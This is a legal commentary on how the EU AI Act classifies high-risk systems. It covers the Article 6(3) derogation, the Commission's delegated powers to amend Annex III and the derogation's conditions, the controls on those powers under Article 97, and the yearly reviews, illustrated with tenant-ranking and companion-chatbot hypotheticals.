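A provider that misclassifies a system by mistake faces a fine under Article 80 if it misses the deadline for bringing the system into compliance. The authority can impose a fine without waiting for a missed deadline if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. Careful documentation of the classification is useful even if the conclusion is wrong, because it is evidence that the provider tried to apply the test honestly.

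Authorities can use the database to choose which systems to check. But a provider who wrongly believes that its system is outside Annex III altogether never registers it, so the database won't help authorities find that system.

### Is the exit too narrow?

Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck report that legal writers consistently criticize the four conditions, arguing that such specific exceptions may rarely apply and that the boundaries between them are unclear. They cite Christiane Wendehorst, in a commentary she edited with Mario Martini, and Schwartmann and Köhler, in a practical guide to the Act. What counts as a "preparatory task" is particularly disputed.

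The European Commission's draft supports the complaint that the conditions overlap. In it, the Commission accepts that a narrow procedural task carried out before an assessment may fall under both (a) and (d). It also calls software that organises CVs in a searchable database a "narrow procedural task" but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. Providers will confuse the two conditions if the Commission does. The practical harm is limited, however, because meeting one condition is enough and a provider can name both in its documentation and in the EU database.

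The complaint about narrowness is more serious. For recruitment, the draft lists nine examples of high-risk systems and five that use the derogation. The five are the CV database and systems that check professional registrations, schedule interviews, audit past hiring with anonymised data and send acknowledgement emails. These are mostly office tasks, and one may doubt whether the email program belonged in Annex III at all. Its provider must still document and register it. The provider of software that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements has to do neither, because the Commission treats that software as outside Annex III. Providers of harmless tools therefore have a reason to argue first that the tool is not listed.

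There is still a good case for keeping the exemption narrow. Providers assess their own products and save a lot of money if they conclude that a product is not high-risk. Job applicants usually cannot tell how software affected their applications, so they would struggle to challenge a lenient assessment. Yusifli, who has studied the legislative history of Article 6(3) and its effect on employment, finds that the final text contains safeguards but that problems remain. She also argues that the Act's product-safety approach does too little to address the unequal power of employers and workers.

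A broader exemption for tools that merely "assist" recruiters would probably let many ranking systems escape high-risk status, because their providers could argue that a person makes the final decision. The conditions would be better with clearer boundaries, but it makes sense to keep them narrow as long as providers assess their own systems.

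## How can the Commission change what counts as high-risk?

The Commission can change some of the AI Act's classification rules without a new law. It can do so by delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law within limits the law itself sets. Article 7 allows it to add, modify or remove uses in Annex III, and Article 6(6) to (8) allows it to add, modify or delete the conditions of the derogation.

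Feiler, Forgó and Nebel give Article 7 only about two pages, according to the table of contents from Globe Law and Business, and the statutory text must fill much of that space.

### Adding a use to Annex III

The Commission can add a use only if it meets both conditions of Article 7(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*:

1. The AI systems are intended for use in one of the eight areas that Annex III already has.
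2. They pose a risk to health and safety, or to fundamental rights, that is at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list.

The second condition requires a comparison of risks. In its first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission accepts that it needs a "demonstrable and comparable risk" and that novelty or public concern is not enough.

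Article 7 doesn't specify which listed system to compare with, though, and Annex III ranges from software that helps police predict reoffending to software that detects cheating in tests. If a new use only has to be as risky as the least risky entry, the Commission can add uses fairly easily. The most natural comparison is with a similar use in the same area, because the possible harms are alike. A court would probably accept that comparison, since the Commission has some discretion.

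To measure the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2), which fall into four groups:

| What the criteria measure | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The system and its use | Its intended purpose (a); how widely people use it or are likely to (b); the kind and amount of data, especially sensitive data such as health data (c); how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it (d) |
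| The harm | Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it (e); how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it would fall mainly on one group (f) |
| The position of the people affected | Whether they can realistically opt out (g); whether they are vulnerable or much less powerful than the deployer (h); whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse (i) |
| Possible reasons against listing | The likely benefits (j); whether EU law already provides effective redress or prevention (k) |

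The Act doesn't weight the criteria, but it restricts two of them in ways that favour listing. Under (i), an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a provider has little room to argue this point. Under (k), the possibility of suing for damages doesn't count as redress. The Commission can also act before anyone is harmed, because potential harm counts under (f).

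### A tenant-ranking system and a companion chatbot

Suppose a company sells landlords a system that ranks applicants for flats by predicting who will damage the property or annoy the neighbours. The system ignores applicants' finances, so it isn't credit scoring, and no other entry in Annex III clearly covers it.

The first condition is probably met. Area 5 includes access to essential private services, and recital 58 of the Act names housing as an essential service. For the second, the closest comparison is credit scoring, which can also keep someone from getting a home. Applicants have much less power than landlords and can hardly opt out if most large landlords use the system.

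One argument against listing the use is that EU law already prohibits racial discrimination in housing, and the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means. But neither requires the provider to put the system through the AI Act's checks before selling it. The case for listing would be strong if the Commission could show that many landlords use such systems. If the use were listed, providers couldn't rely on the derogation, because the system profiles applicants.

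Adding a use to Annex III could make existing systems non-compliant immediately. The transitional rule for existing products covers only systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, so it wouldn't cover a ranking system launched in 2028, before its use was listed. To prevent this, the delegated act would need its own transition period.

Now suppose another company sells a chatbot that acts as a companion for lonely adults and adapts its replies to keep them talking. It might damage the mental health of vulnerable people, and the risk might be as great as that of some listed uses. But companionship belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Commission can't add this use however strong the evidence is. (If the chatbot inferred emotions from the user's voice, that function would already be listed under biometrics.)

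Only Parliament and the Council could add companion chatbots, by amending the Act. That can be quick. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, although the legislators were under unusual pressure because the high-risk duties were due to start soon.

### Removing or narrowing a use

Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use from Annex III under two conditions. The AI systems concerned must no longer pose any significant risk to fundamental rights, health or safety, judged by the same eleven criteria, and the removal must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition leaves some room for removing a use that another EU law now regulates just as well.

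This test is stricter than the reverse of the one for additions. Even if a use's risk has fallen below that of everything else on the list, the use must stay listed as long as the risk is still significant. The words "no longer" also suggest that something must have changed since the legislators listed the use, so the Commission would have a weak case for removing it merely because it thought they had been too cautious in 2024.

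It is less clear which test applies when the Commission narrows an entry, for example by taking scheduling software out of the entry on recruitment. Article 7(1) covers "modifying" a use, and Article 7(3) covers "removing" systems. In the general part of its draft guidelines, the Commission mentions amending and removing uses together under Article 7(3), but in its review it puts modification under Article 7(1), as the Act does.

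The removal test makes more sense for narrowing a use case on the list. The test in Article 7(1) is for deciding whether systems are dangerous enough to be listed, so it doesn't help decide whether some of them should be taken off. If that test applied to narrowing, the Commission could also avoid the safeguard on overall protection by calling a partial deletion a modification.

### Changing the conditions of the derogation

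The other power concerns the four conditions in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. It works differently in each direction:

- **Adding or modifying a condition.** The Commission *may* do this under Article 6(6) if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk of harm.
- **Deleting a condition.** The Commission *must* do this under Article 6(7) if there is equally concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

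Under Article 6(8), no change to the conditions may reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides. Changes must also be consistent with any additions to Annex III and take account of technological and market developments.

If studies in several courts found that one type of legal research tool had no effect on judgments, even though it met none of the four conditions for exemption, the Commission could add a condition describing such tools. But the existing conditions apply across all of Annex III, and a new one that did the same would also exempt research tools that police use to weigh evidence. Studies of judges would provide little evidence about how the tools affect police, so the Commission would need either more evidence or a condition limited to courts.

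The Commission can change the list of conditions but not the profiling exception, which is in a separate subparagraph of Article 6(3). It therefore can't respond to Nannini's complaint that the exception covers harmless personalisation by rewriting the exception. It could only remove or narrow the relevant use in Annex III, which requires meeting a harder test.

The two powers also affect the provider of a harmless tool differently. If the Commission removes the use from Annex III, the provider has no classification duties left, but if it adds a condition, the provider must still document its assessment and register the system. Authorities then have a record to check, which is a reason to prefer adding a condition when the evidence of harmlessness is good but not overwhelming.

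### Who controls the Commission?

Article 97 sets the controls on both powers. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 97*, the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months before the end, so by around the start of November 2028.

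Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from every member state. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either stops the act, but objecting isn't easy because the EU treaties require a majority of all members in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. They can't amend the act, only accept or reject it whole.

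Parliament or the Council can also revoke either power at any time. Revocation would not affect delegated acts already in force, so they could not use it to undo a listing they dislike.

The Commission cannot use its Article 97 powers to amend Annex I. Parliament and the Council themselves moved machinery between Annex I's two sections through the Omnibus. The Commission has some indirect influence on the Annex I route, because a system is high-risk under that route only if product law requires an independent check. For instance, the Machinery Regulation lets the Commission change the list of machines that need stricter conformity procedures, which can affect whether an AI safety component in a machine is high-risk.

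The Omnibus left both classification powers as they were. It amended Article 97 only to add two powers that do not affect which systems are high-risk. One lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with product law, and the other lets it update the codes that describe what independent assessment bodies may assess.

The Omnibus made it unclear when the Commission can start using the two powers. The postponement also covers Article 7, which will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Only the paragraph on guidelines is exempt, so the two powers may be postponed as well. If so, the Commission can use them for only about twenty months of the first five-year period.

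The Commission seems able to use its powers to change what counts as high-risk even before the high-risk rules apply. Article 97 grants the powers from August 2024, and the legislators repeated that date when they rewrote the paragraph in July 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules is also worded "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", which fits duties attached to systems better than powers of the Commission. In its review, the European Commission likewise takes the view that monitoring and revision of the rules apply before the high-risk rules do. The question of timing makes little practical difference, since a use added early would bring no high-risk duties before December 2027 anyway.

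### The yearly review

Under Article 112, the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the uses in Annex III and report to Parliament and Council (European Commission, *Article 112*). By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also assess whether to extend the eight areas or add new ones. The second review is the relevant one for a use like the companion chatbot, and it could lead only to a proposal for legislation.

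The European Commission's first yearly report, dated 20 May 2026, draws on the views of member states, a public consultation and databases of AI incidents. Many member states at the meetings saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought a change would be premature because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and the classification guidelines were missing.

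This is weak evidence that the list is complete. The meetings took place in May and June 2025, almost a year before the report, and the member states mostly described their own lack of experience. In the same round of meetings, a majority of those consulted also saw no need to extend the list of prohibited practices, but by July 2026 the EU had added the ninth prohibition, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

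Experience with the rules will also help the Commission more in deciding which uses to remove from the list than which to add. Once the duties apply, providers of listed systems must report serious incidents, and these reports will show over time whether a listed use is as dangerous as the legislators feared. Providers of unlisted systems don't have that duty, so the evidence for adding a use will have to come from complaints, researchers, journalists and incident databases.

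The Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act under either power by early December 2026. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, it describes both only as powers it may use. It is less certain whether a proposal has circulated since then, but one would be surprising so soon after member states called changes premature.

### Guidelines instead of delegated acts

For now, the Commission influences classification mainly through its guidelines. These only explain how the Commission reads the Act, so a court that reads it differently can ignore them. A delegated act changes the text itself, and providers, authorities and courts must apply the new text unless the Court of Justice annuls it.

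In practice, the distinction between amending Annex III and issuing guidelines on it is less clear. For example, the draft guidelines exclude credit checks for holiday loans, although point 5(b) contains no such exclusion. To add the exclusion to Annex III by delegated act, the Commission would have to show that these checks no longer pose a significant risk and that overall protection would not fall, and Parliament or the Council could then object. To put it in guidelines, the Commission has to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but it doesn't have to meet those two conditions and faces no veto.

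If market surveillance authorities follow the guidelines, a lender's supplier may notice little difference between the guidelines and a delegated act until someone brings a case. The guidelines would then give the supplier a good argument but no exemption. An exclusion that departs this far from the wording belongs in a delegated act, where the Commission would have to justify it under the tests in Article 7.
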